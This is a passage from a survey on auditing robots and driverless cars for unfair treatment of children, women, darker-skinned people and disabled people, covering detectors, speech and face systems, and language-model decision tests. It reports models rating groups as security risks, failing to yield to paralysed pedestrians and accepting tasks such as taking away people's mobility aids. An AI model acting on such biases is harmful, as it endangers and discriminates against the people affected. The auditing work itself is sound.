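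The gap between children and adults can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. A detector called CSP missed 37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children, a gap of about 13 points. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a gap of 21 points and a ratio of five to one. Faster R-CNN is still the better detector for children, because it misses about half as many. From day to night, the gap grows from 22 to 25 points, but the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.7 because the detectors also miss many more adults at night.

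The child figures rest on only 591 labels, and the night-time percentages correspond to just 71 children. Still, the result agrees with Brandão's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), the analysis that Londoño and colleagues cite, which found that all 24 detectors missed children more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues put Brandão's ratio at about 1.3 to 1.4. The problem evidently persists, but nobody can conclude from the two ratios that it has got worse, because Brandão's detectors mostly used older techniques and the test images differed.

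Gender made little difference on average, and the 1.2-point gap was not statistically significant. At night, however, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, six of them significantly. The cause is unclear, and the evidence for one candidate, poor contrast, is weak. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* concluded that low contrast makes detection less fair to women and children, but the later version found no consistent pattern, except that the pictures with the highest contrast had the smallest gaps.

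The average age gap was no smaller in rain (21.57 points) than in dry weather (21.28), although the later version suggests that rain may reduce bias. It bases this on three of the four pedestrian-only detectors, which no longer showed a significant age gap in rainy images. That is probably a small-sample effect, since the child miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a sample of only 20 children.

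### Small figures in the image

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. Children's bounding boxes tend to be smaller than adults', and the boxes of people the detectors missed tend to be smaller than those of people they found. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. Distant adults also have small boxes, so a stronger test would compare children and adults whose boxes are equally tall. If the gap disappeared at every height, the detectors would be bad at detecting small figures in general, but if some of it remained, something else about children, such as their proportions or movement, would be involved.

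The answer matters to engineers, who would have to choose between sharper cameras and more pictures of children. It matters much less to the child. A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance:

height in pixels = f × H / d

where f depends on the camera, H is the person's height and d is the distance. Suppose a detector reliably finds an adult 1.7 m tall from 40 m away. A girl of 1.1 m reaches the same size in the image at 40 × 1.1 / 1.7, or about 26 m. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) covers the extra 14 m in 1.4 seconds. So even if size accounts for the entire gap, the car has less time to stop for her.

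### The dispute over skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, reported that standard detectors do worse on people with darker skin. They divided people in the BDD100K dataset into Fitzpatrick skin types 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, using only those close enough for their bounding boxes to cover at least 10,000 pixels. They scored eight versions of two standard detectors by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms across all confidence thresholds.

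When a detector's box had to overlap the labeled box around a person by 75% to count as a match, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 50%, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors apparently found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

Wilson and colleagues looked for explanations other than skin tone. When they excluded people who stood partly behind something, the gap remained, with scores of 74.6% for lighter-skinned people and 62.1% for darker-skinned people. Darkness did not explain it either, because at night the detector scored better on darker-skinned people, though there were only 15 of them. The way annotators draw boxes is another possible cause. The detectors had learned from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs in which a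 person's box generally leaves out an umbrella or suitcase, whereas boxes in BDD100K often include it. When the team trained one detector on BDD100K instead, the gap at 75% overlap shrank from 9.5 points to 6.3, so differences in box-drawing may explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

The test's main weakness is its sample, which had 387 lighter-skinned people and 100 darker-skinned ones. The team estimates that a single model's score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points. Wilson and colleagues take some confidence from seeing the gap in every model, but all eight models were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so this is weaker evidence than eight tests on separate groups of people would be.

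Li and colleagues used a larger sample, with 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. Those counts match the labels Wilson's team had gathered for BDD100K's training images, so the two studies' material overlaps closely. Under the 50% rule, Li's team found that the detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, by an average of 0.44 points. Wilson's team also found almost no gap at 50%, so the two results barely conflict.

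The detectors varied around this average. RetinaNet missed 8.3% of lighter-skinned people and 4.4% of darker-skinned people. Two other general detectors had smaller gaps in the same direction, and all three gaps were statistically significant. Three of the pedestrian-only detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, but none of those gaps was significant by the usual test. An auditor should therefore test the particular detector in the robot rather than rely on an average over eight others.

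Much of the public confusion comes from the first version of Li's study, which appeared in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. It reported a 7.52-point gap that disadvantaged darker-skinned people. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* publicised that result and added that the bias grew in low light and low contrast. The next version had a new title and reported the 0.44-point figure. The number of images and skin-tone labels had not changed, so the reversal probably came from how the team ran or scored the detectors. The retitled paper's introduction still mentions significant bias across skin-tone groups, two sentences before it reports that the average difference is small.

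Later papers have added to the confusion by misreporting the evidence. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson's study as finding 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. But the 2.8 points match the study's result for all hours of the day (54.6% against 51.8%), and at night it found higher precision for darker-skinned people.

The 75% result still matters for a robot, because a planner that keeps one metre from the edge of a box will pass too close to somebody whose box is too narrow. A tester should report both overlap levels, since a detector could pass at 50% and still locate some people inaccurately.

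### Posture and hidden legs

The way people stand also affects whether detectors find them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used images of 194,909 labelled pedestrians from 31 European cities, all more than 60 pixels tall. The labels mark 17 points on each body, such as knees and wrists, and record which are hidden. Software used these points to work out whether each person's legs were straight and together, whether an elbow was bent, and which way the person faced.

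At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed people with straight, parallel legs 6.8 points more often than people with bent or open legs. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. This is worrying because someone crossing in front of a car is side-on to it, and someone waiting at the curb often stands with straight legs.

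Hidden legs were a bigger problem. Miss rates rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose. A detector is therefore more likely to miss a person behind a low wall or a parked car, even when their head and shoulders are visible.

With so many pedestrians, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the study also reports Cohen's h, a measure of how large the gap is regardless of sample size:

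h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The average h was about 0.16 for leg posture and about 0.55 for a hidden ankle or knee. By the same formula, Li's gap between children and adults has an h of about 0.43, so it is much larger than the posture effect and somewhat smaller than the effect of hidden legs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and detectors.

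Size does not explain these results. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, and every gap kept its direction. Li's explanation of the age gap still needs a similar check.

The study did not analyze wheelchair users separately, and its results don't clearly show how well the detectors would work for them. People were easier to detect with bent knees than with straight ones, which might help when someone is seated. But a wheel or footrest can hide the joints that matter most for detection.

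### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Li's team left disability out of its tests because it considered the trait hard to identify consistently from a vehicle's camera. That is true of many disabilities but not of a wheelchair in plain view. The bigger obstacle is that ordinary street images show few wheelchair users, so the evidence on mobility aids comes from small or specialised tests.

Some detectors cannot identify a wheelchair, because they can only output the categories in their training labels. *WeHelp* (2024) describes a robot built to follow a wheelchair user. Its off-the-shelf detector recognised 80 kinds of object, but not wheelchairs, so the robot's makers had to detect every person in view and then use a workaround to pick out the one in the wheelchair. Such a detector may still find the seated person, but its output does not include the information the planner needs to predict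 that this person will roll rather than walk.

Sometimes the detector doesn't find the person either. *WheelPose* (2024) shows several wheelchair users whom a standard model missed completely, including some in very bright or very dark scenes. A wheelchair user facing the camera looks much like anyone else sitting down, but when they turn away, the chair blocks the view of their body and the model often gets their posture wrong. The paper includes these pictures to illustrate improvements from a new training method, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

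*PMMA* trains seven detectors on labelled examples of people with mobility aids and reports scores for each kind of aid. The best detector overall, YOLOX, had an average precision of 72.2% for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44.1% for people without aids and 8.8% for people with canes. The last score understates how often cane users are detected, because the detectors often found the person but overlooked the cane, and labelling a cane user "pedestrian" counts as an error. That mistake is tolerable in a car that only has to brake, but not in a robot that should give a slow walker more time.

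There are also reasons to be cautious about the good wheelchair score. Graduate students played all the parts, using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in one parking lot on one day. Some of the test frames came from a video that also supplied training frames, so a detector could do well by learning what those three wheelchairs looked like. The camera was also four metres up on a pole, whereas a delivery robot's camera is at about knee or waist height.

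Powered chairs may be harder to recognise than manual ones. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), every model identified a smaller share of the powered chairs than of the manual ones. The test had only 47 pictures of powered chairs and 147 of manual ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models also had to choose from a fixed list of types, and such models can give a confident wrong answer when shown an unfamiliar aid. A tester should include a few unusual devices and some unusual ways of using ordinary ones, such as pushing a chair backward with the feet, as the friend in Moura's account does.

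A vehicle that locates a person accurately can still endanger them by labelling them wrongly. The artist and programmer Joseph Wilk says in Giles (2026), *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, that driverless cars often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. Wilk, who was speaking as Uber prepared to start trials in London with a safety driver in each car, gave no error rate, but the claim is easy to test. A prediction module that takes a wheelchair for a bicycle may predict that it will go faster, keep to the road and swing wide on a turn.

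Some systems detect people and mobility aids separately and then pair them by proximity. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* describes one dataset that uses this approach. Testers of these systems also have to count how often a wheelchair is paired with the wrong person. A companion standing beside a wheelchair user would be a good test case.

### From single images to working vehicles

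These detectors are research models that process one image at a time, whereas a production vehicle processes many images a second and may also have lidar and radar. A 44% miss rate for children in single images therefore does not mean that a car will fail to detect 44% of children.

Tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, gives the machine several chances to find somebody. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of missing a child five times in a row would be 0.4389⁵, or about 1.6%, and for an adult it would be 0.2375⁵, or about 0.08%. The extra frames would make both safer, but the child would be about 22 times as likely as the adult to go unseen, up from 1.8 times in a single image.

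But misses are not really independent. A girl who is small and half hidden in one frame is usually small and half hidden in the next, so extra frames help her less than the calculation suggests. Tracking can also fail. In one *PMMA* test video with 35 people or groups to follow, the best combination of detector and tracker split them into 451 separate tracks. Each time a track breaks, the machine may lose its record of how fast the person was moving. Small robots may also have few frames to work with. The detector in *WeHelp* ran at only two or three frames a second, and at that rate a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves half a metre or more between frames.

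Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and skin tone should not affect it as they might affect a camera. Size is still a problem, because a short person reflects fewer laser points than a tall one at the same distance. *DROW* (2016) tested a detector that used a flat laser scan to find wheelchairs and walkers. The detector did well on wheelchairs and less well on walkers, largely because it confused the two, but it usually located the aid accurately even when it gave the wrong label. This is encouraging for collision avoidance, but the result is ten years old, comes from one detector, and includes no comparison by age, sex or skin tone.

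There is little evidence about vehicles already on sale. Streetsblog San Francisco's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports on a study that advised against relying solely on a vehicle's automation to detect and avoid pedestrians. The night-time flaw is relevant because Li's detectors also did worst at night, and worst of all for children. However, the article doesn't establish that emergency braking fails some groups more than others.

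Makers could settle much of this by publishing detection rates by group for the complete sensor system. According to King's College London, Li's team hoped manufacturers would be more open about how their detectors are trained and how they perform. Until then, the laboratory results are best used to choose situations to test on a closed course, such as a child-sized dummy at dusk, a pedestrian side-on behind a low wall, or a powered wheelchair seen from behind. The objection is much weaker for a cheap delivery or household robot that relies on one camera, because its detector has less to back it up.

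### Speech

A robot that takes spoken instructions can find a person perfectly and still fail to understand them. Testers usually score speech recognition by word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the module replaces with others, D the number it drops, I the number it adds, and N the number the person said. If someone tells a robot "do not come any closer" and the module drops the word "not", the error rate is only one in five, but the instruction now means the opposite. It therefore makes sense to also measure how often a robot responds correctly to commands, and to compare that rate between groups.

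The best-known comparison by race, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. These averages understate the difference in usefulness, since the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than a fifth of the clips of Black speakers but in fewer than 2% of those of white speakers.

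When Koenecke's team compared identical phrases, the gap was just as large, which suggests that the systems had more trouble with pronunciation and rhythm than with unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary. Speech recognition has changed a lot since 2020, so a robot built in 2026 may not have the same 16-point gap. Comparing identical phrases is still a good way to audit a robot. Speakers of different dialects can read the same commands at the same distance from it, with the same background traffic noise.

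Speech systems may also cut off people with speech impairments by mistaking a pause for the end of a sentence. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea et al., 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter, who said that speech systems often misunderstood them or cut them off. Tests with trimmed recordings won't reveal the cutting off, because each recording already ends where the sentence does. The test has to use live speech or a continuous recording with the pauses left in.

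Speech recognition needs separate testing by age because children have higher voices and less settled pronunciation than adults, and some older people speak quietly or slowly. A robot's makers can most easily test it on working-age adults, but in a school or hospital ward, few of the people who speak to it may be that age.

The harm caused by a speech recognition error depends on the robot's job. If a hotel robot mishears a request for towels, the guest can repeat it, but if a care robot mishears someone who has fallen, that person may have no other way to call for help. A visitor who answers a guard robot's challenge truthfully but in an unfamiliar accent could appear to be refusing to answer. Owners can sometimes learn how to phrase commands for their robot or train it on their voice, but a bystander who shouts "stop" gets only one attempt.

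### Faces

People often use "face recognition" to mean any of three tasks. Detection finds where the faces are in an image. Classification assigns a label, such as a gender or an age group. Recognition in the strict sense compares a face with stored ones to identify the person. A robot may need only detection, for example to turn toward whoever is speaking. An error rate measured on one task is little guide to the error rates on the others.

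In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) tested face detection. One annotator labelled the faces in 16,256 photographs by perceived ethnicity and sex, and the team then trained the YOLOv5 detector on some of the photographs. The detector found a lower share of Black people's faces than of Asian, Indian or white people's faces. In one version, which left Asian faces out of the training data, it found 85.7% of Black people's faces and between 89.5% and 92.0% of the other groups' faces.

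Leaving Black people's faces out of the training data lowered the detection rate for those faces to 83.5%. That is a small drop for a detector that had never seen such faces, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain unequal detection. The labels are based on one person's judgement, and the team removed photographs with very small, very blurred or heavily hidden faces, which a robot would often encounter on a dark street.

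The differences between the sexes were smaller, with 76.0% of women's faces detected against 73.0% of men's. When Moussi and colleagues removed women's faces from the training data, the gap shrank by more than half, mainly because the rate for women fell to 74.5%, while the rate for men barely changed (73.1%). This detector was fairer by the study's disparity measure, which is the spread of detection rates between groups, even though it detected women's faces less often and men's about as often as before.

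The famous early result in this field came from Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*. It found that commercial software for classifying people by gender was almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026). A follow-up audit found that the companies named in the first had since narrowed the gaps substantially. The old figures are therefore a poor guide to current products, but the two audits show that publishing results by group can push makers to act. Few robots need to classify people by gender, and a reception robot, for example, could greet people with "hello" instead of "sir" or "madam".

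A face recognition system can mistake one person for another (a false match) or fail to recognise somebody whose face is on file (a missed match). The largest public comparison is Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Across nearly 200 algorithms, false-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Missed-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Some algorithms had much smaller gaps than others, and the industry has advanced since 2019, so these figures are a reason to test a particular product but don't show how it will perform.

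A missed match, in which the robot fails to recognize someone it should, is the usual nuisance with robots that serve people. A household robot may not accept a grandmother's orders, or a delivery robot may keep her parcel locked inside. She can normally fall back on a code or a phone, if the manufacturer has provided one she can use.

For a robot that guards a building, a false match is the worse error. Suppose the robot compares passers-by with a list of banned people, and 5,000 people from each of two groups pass it every day. If its false-match rate is 1 in 10,000 for the first group and 1 in 1,000 for the second, it will wrongly report about one person from the first group every two days and five from the second group every day. Wilson and colleagues mention a real case of this error, in which the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's software had matched a number of darker-skinned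 members of Congress to police mugshots. Someone whom a robot reports to a security guard at night may find the mistake much harder to clear up than a member of Congress would.

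## Testing decisions made by language and vision-language models

After a robot has detected and understood the people around it, it must decide how to act toward them. In some robots, a language model makes or helps make that decision. Language models learn from text that contains many claims about kinds of people, so their choices can change when the description of a person changes. Testers must check whether this happens in decisions where the description should make no difference.

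### How a language model chooses an action

Free text is a poor way to control a robot. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the robot doesn't have one. Their system, SayCan, gives the model a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The model doesn't write anything. It scores how likely each description is as the next step of a reply to the instruction, while a separate module estimates whether the robot could carry out that skill from where it is. The robot multiplies the two numbers and takes the skill with the highest result:

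chosen skill = the π that maximises p(ℓ_π | i) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

Here i is the instruction, ℓ_π is the description of skill π, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and c_π means that the skill succeeds. The first probability measures usefulness and the second feasibility. Multiplying them assumes that a failed skill makes no progress. After the robot carries out the skill, SayCan adds the skill's description to the text and scores the whole list again, repeating this until "done" scores highest. Ahn and colleagues tested this on 101 tasks with a real robot, and the feasibility estimates nearly doubled its performance.

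The instruction can refer to people, although nothing in the formula does. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* uses a prompt that offers three distances, CLOSE, MODERATE and FAR, and ends with the robot about to choose one for "a German person". The tester then replaces "German" with another description and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

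| Option | Score for "German" | Score for "autistic" | Feasibility in a narrow corridor | "Autistic" score × feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSE | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| MODERATE | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| FAR | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

In an open room, where every distance is feasible, the robot stands at a moderate distance from the German person and far from the autistic one. In the narrow corridor it stands at a moderate distance from both, because there isn't room for any other distance. A test run only in the corridor would miss the bias. The study avoids this by setting every feasibility to 1, so it tests the language model but not the rest of the robot.

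Taking the highest score also means that a tiny change in a score can alter the robot's action even when a much larger one may not. If FAR rises from 0.39 to 0.41, it overtakes MODERATE at 0.40 and the robot moves back. If FAR rises from 0.05 to 0.39, MODERATE is still highest and the action stays the same. It makes sense to record both the scores and the choices, because a change in scores that doesn't affect the action in one room could affect it in a slightly different one.

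### Blocks with faces on them

The first experiments on this kind of bias in robots used pictures instead of written descriptions. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published system that controls a robot arm using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. In simulation, they put two blocks in front of the arm, each covered with a passport-style photograph of a different person, and gave commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". They ran 1.3 million trials using 62 commands. The people in the photographs had classified their own race and sex.

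The robot put blocks with men's faces in the box in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. It packed white people's faces more often than Black, Latino or Asian people's. The gap was statistically significant for 27 of the 28 possible pairs of race-and-sex groups, and the largest gap was 11.7 percentage points.

The robot chose Black men about 10% more often when the command said "criminal" than when it used the neutral phrase "person block", and Latino men about 10% more often when it said "janitor". Both figures are scaled by the rate for white men. "Doctor" made the robot less likely to choose women of any ethnicity, and "homemaker" made it more likely to choose Black women and Latinas.

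Hundt and colleagues count any statistically significant difference as a malignant stereotype, but with 1.3 million trials, even small differences can be significant. The shifts of around 10% are therefore more convincing than the 27 significant pairings. The test covered only one system, in simulation, and included no disabled or nonbinary group.

A photograph can't show that somebody is a criminal or a doctor, so the robot should have packed neither block in response to those commands. It left both alone in 33% of trials. The study counts these as refusals, although the robot had no way of declining a command and presumably just failed to pack anything. Hundt and colleagues point out, as a criticism of the system, that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100%. This is also a reason not to use the refusal rate as the only test, since a broken robot would pass it.

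### Describing the person in words

Hundt also co-wrote *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* with three other researchers, published in the International Journal of Social Robotics in 2025. They applied SayCan's scoring method to two language models, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Both models were already old when the journal published the results.

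The team wrote one set of prompts in which the robot rates or responds to a single person, for example by choosing a facial expression or deciding how far to trust a co-worker. In another set, the robot picks one of two people to help or to ask for help. They filled these prompts with descriptions based on gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, such as "nonbinary person" and "wheelchair user". They also included some words that many people find offensive, because users might say them to a robot. Here are some of the results for four tasks.

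| Task | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a co-worker | Low for people described as blind, mute, paralysed or "gypsy" | Low for Black, Nigerian and nonspeaking people, among others, and also for "man" and "adult" |
| Security risk | Close to zero chance of a "high" rating for most people, but about 50% for Iraqis | About 40% chance of "high" on average, and at least 50% for Black, Palestinian, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others |
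| Facial expression | Sadness for Palestinian, blind, mute and paralysed people and amputees | Disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people, and fear for Arab people |
| Rescue | Low priority for white, atheist, able-bodied and cisgender people | Low priority for white, American, Indian, Kenyan, Buddhist and able-bodied people, among others |

Many of these results match familiar prejudices, but several don't. Mistral 7B gave a man a low trust rating, and a Christian got the same look of disgust as a Muslim or a Jew. In the rescue task, the groups that fared worse were mostly those that are usually privileged. The researchers consider the rescue results mostly positive, because disasters tend to harm disabled people and minorities more.

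That is a reasonable argument for sending more rescue teams to a neglected district. It is much weaker for choosing between two people, because identity is a poor guide to who is in danger. An able-bodied man under a collapsed wall needs help more urgently than a wheelchair user who is already outside. There is also no obvious reason why a Buddhist or an atheist should need rescuing less than anyone else. Giving somebody a low priority for being white fits the definition of direct discrimination just as well as giving him one for not being white. A better test would state each person's injuries in the prompt and check whether people with the same injuries get the same priority.

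When a robot needed help to carry a heavy box and had to choose between two people, GPT-3.5 almost always chose a nondisabled person over a disabled one, by an average of 98 percentage points, even when the disability, such as deafness, didn't affect lifting. It also favoured nondisabled people for help with cooking dinner, by 67 points. When a hotel robot had to choose whose luggage to carry, the model favoured disabled guests by 97 points. Offering them help first may well be right, but together these choices treat disabled people as always needing help and never able to give it. Mistral 7B favoured disabled people for carrying the box, by 33 points, and also tended to pick children and older people over adults. This looks more like a failure to understand what the task requires than prejudice.

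These results offer three lessons for anyone writing such a test. First, two names for the same group can produce different choices. In the hotel, GPT-3.5 favoured a white guest over an "African American" one but a "Black" guest over a white one. Both models also put the chance of a dirty room higher for a "gypsy", a word that many Romani people regard as a slur, than for a "Romani" person. Testers should therefore try several terms for each group, including those that customers will use. Second, the order of the two people can affect the result, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Third, traits can combine unpredictably. Mistral 7B put the chance of a dirty room at about 20% for a white autistic man and about 50% for a Black autistic man.

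The study also boils each task down to a single figure for how evenly the bad outcomes are spread. It takes the distribution of groups, given that the model produced a harmful output, and measures its distance from an even one:

uniformity = 100% × (1 − d)

where d is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if every group is equally likely to be on the receiving end and 1 if the distribution is as uneven as possible. Mistral 7B scored at least 61% on every combination of task and trait, while GPT-3.5 scored 20% or less on several. But GPT-3.5 gave hardly any chance of a harmful output to most people, and Mistral 7B gave a moderate chance to nearly everyone. A model that distrusted the whole human race equally would score 100%. The figure is only useful next to the rate of harmful outputs itself.

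In another part of the study, which did not depend on naming anyone's identity in the usual sense, the researchers gave four chatbots, as they stood in December 2023, a list of 31 harmful tasks for a robot and asked whether each was acceptable. The only task all four accepted was taking mobility aids away from their users without permission. Each chatbot got each question once, so a repeat might turn out differently. A chatbot could also have read the command as tidying up, but that reading is part of the danger, because a rule such as "clear loose objects out of the way" applies to everyone's belongings but can prevent people who need mobility aids from leaving the room.

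### A paired test for yielding

The rescue and luggage tasks are rather abstract. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* tests a decision that driverless cars make constantly, whether to stop for somebody who wants to cross. The researchers had in mind the racial bias of human drivers. In one US study, drivers were less likely to yield to Black pedestrians, who therefore waited 32% longer than white ones.

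The FairYield benchmark starts from three collections of real street images. The researchers took pictures with one labelled pedestrian and selected 3,346 in which that person was close to the car and about to cross, checking the next frame to see whether they did. A vision-language model, Qwen-3-VL, wrote a short description of each scene. The researchers removed words that revealed the pedestrian's gender and discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes.

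They then added one piece of information to each scene, such as that the pedestrian was a woman, blind or not well off, and asked a language model whether the car should stop. Since the road, the traffic and the pedestrian's movements stay the same, a different answer must come from the added words. This design also avoids the problem that few street images show wheelchair users, because every group appears in all 3,157 scenes. The margin of error on a single rate is below 2 percentage points, although scenes cut from the same video are probably not fully independent.

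Of the four models tested, Qwen-3 had yielding rates that varied by far the most between groups. It yielded to 61% of women and 92% of people whose gender was unstated, and significantly less often to women than to men. For people described as paralysed, the rate was just 10%, so its answer was to drive on in about 2,840 of the 3,157 scenes. People described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD also had some of the lowest rates, and some combinations of gender with disability, ethnicity or age had low rates too.

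The other models stopped almost every time. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability description except "paralysed", where the rate fell to 95%. Mistral yielded to 98% of women and 97% of men, a significant difference in the opposite direction from Qwen-3's. GPT-4o's gaps between groups were smaller still, and most were not significant. It yielded slightly more often to Jewish pedestrians than to Muslim, Christian or Sikh ones, but the differences were about half a percentage point, which is very small compared with Qwen-3's.

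The drop from 92% to 61% combines the effect of describing the person as a woman with the effect of adding any description at all. Qwen-3 generally yielded more when it had no personal details or when they were "unclear". Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a blue coat, would be a useful control. If "in a blue coat" brought the rate down to 70%, most of the drop would come from the extra words. The comparison between women and men doesn't have this problem, because both descriptions add the same amount of description.

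The result for "paralysed" may have another explanation. The model could have taken the word to mean that the person was unable to move and so could not be about to cross, whatever the rest of the description said. That would be a misunderstanding rather than hostility, but it would still endanger a paralysed woman crossing in a powered chair. Because all four models yielded less to paralysed people, this is the description to try first in any new test.

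Because the same scenes recur for every group, a tester can look at the individual scenes in which the answer changed. McNemar's test does this. If b is the number of scenes in which the model yields only to the man and c the number in which it yields only to the woman, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose b is 60 and c is 30. The gap is then 30 scenes out of 3,157, or about 1 point, and χ² = 30² / 90 = 10, which is clearly significant. The 90 scenes are also worth reading, since they may have something in common, such as a pedestrian standing between parked cars.

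FairYield has no matched scenes in which the person stays on the sidewalk, so it can measure something close to an equal opportunity difference but not equalised odds. A model that always stopped would score perfectly, which may partly explain why three of the four models scored so well.

### The same question asked about pictures

Finding two photographs of the same crossing that differ only in the pedestrian is much harder than changing one word in a text, so the researchers used what they call a self-consistency test for vision-language models. They showed each model the 23,812 images from which they had drawn the text scenes and asked whether the pedestrian meant to cross, and whether the car had to stop for the person to cross safely. They kept the images for which the model answered yes to both questions, then asked it whether the car should stop and, separately, what the pedestrian's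 gender, skin tone and other traits were. If the model has already answered that a stop is needed, its decision shouldn't vary with the traits it assigned to the pedestrian.

The four models' decisions about whether a car should stop varied with how they labelled people. With Qwen-2.5-VL, the car would stop for 7% of people labelled as fair-skinned, 6% of those labelled as brown, and none of those labelled as dark-skinned. With Qwen-3-VL, it would stop for 35% of people labelled as women and 28% of those labelled as men. With LLaVA-NeXT, it would stop for half of the people labelled as Indian and fewer than 4% of people in nearly every other group. With SPHINX, it would stop for about 20% of people labelled as Black and 10% of those labelled as white, so not all four models share the bias of American drivers.

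The low yielding rates are more alarming than the gaps between groups. The typical rate ranged from 1% for LLaVA-NeXT to 30% for Qwen-3-VL, even though the model had just agreed in every scene that the car needed to stop. A car that fails to yield to 93% of fair-skinned pedestrians is treating them badly too. No one should let such a model control a car's brakes, so its skin-tone gap is weak evidence of bias in cars that anyone would build.

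The evidence for the gap is also weaker than the evidence from the text scenes. People with different labels appear in different pictures, which may differ in other ways that affect the decision. In a dim image, for example, a model might be more likely both to label someone's skin as dark and to miss them stepping off the curb. The model also supplies the trait labels, which could be wrong. The researchers therefore describe the result as more yielding when the model predicts a certain trait, rather than more yielding to people who have it, and they say the test is less robust than the text version.

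The test could not include GPT-4o because it would not answer questions about people's gender or ethnicity. That is probably a sensible safeguard, but it blocks this kind of audit. An auditor could avoid this problem by having human annotators label the pedestrians and asking the model only whether to stop. Filming several people making the same crossing on a closed course would be better still, because it would turn the picture test into a proper paired test.

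### Who gets help first in different countries

Social robots, which talk to people and assist them in places such as care homes and hotels, raise a further difficulty because people in different countries disagree about who should take priority. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested whether language models reflect those disagreements. They adapted the dilemmas from the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people worldwide chose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, so that the choice was whom a robot should help first.

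The nine scenarios covered choices between many people and few, young and old, and high status and low. In one, a hotel robot could evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. In another, a chief executive and a homeless patient needed the same rehabilitation session. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) responded to each scenario in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With 100 runs for each of four prompt styles, the total was 57,600 decisions.

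Ng and Kasneci compared how often a model chose, say, the larger group in each country with how strongly people there had favoured the larger group in the original experiment. They used Kendall's τ, which looks at the countries two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four countries make six pairs. If the model matches the public's order on four pairs, reverses it on one and ties the last, τ is (4 − 1) / 6 = 0.5. A perfect match gives 1, and no relationship gives about 0. The overall τ was 0.086. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315.

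In English and Spanish, about 31% of the models' results both followed the order of the countries and favoured the same side as the public, compared with 19% in Chinese and 17% in Japanese. Some of the matches in English and Spanish were luck, because the models often made the same choice almost every time in those languages, and this counted as a match when the rates for the other countries happened to be lower.

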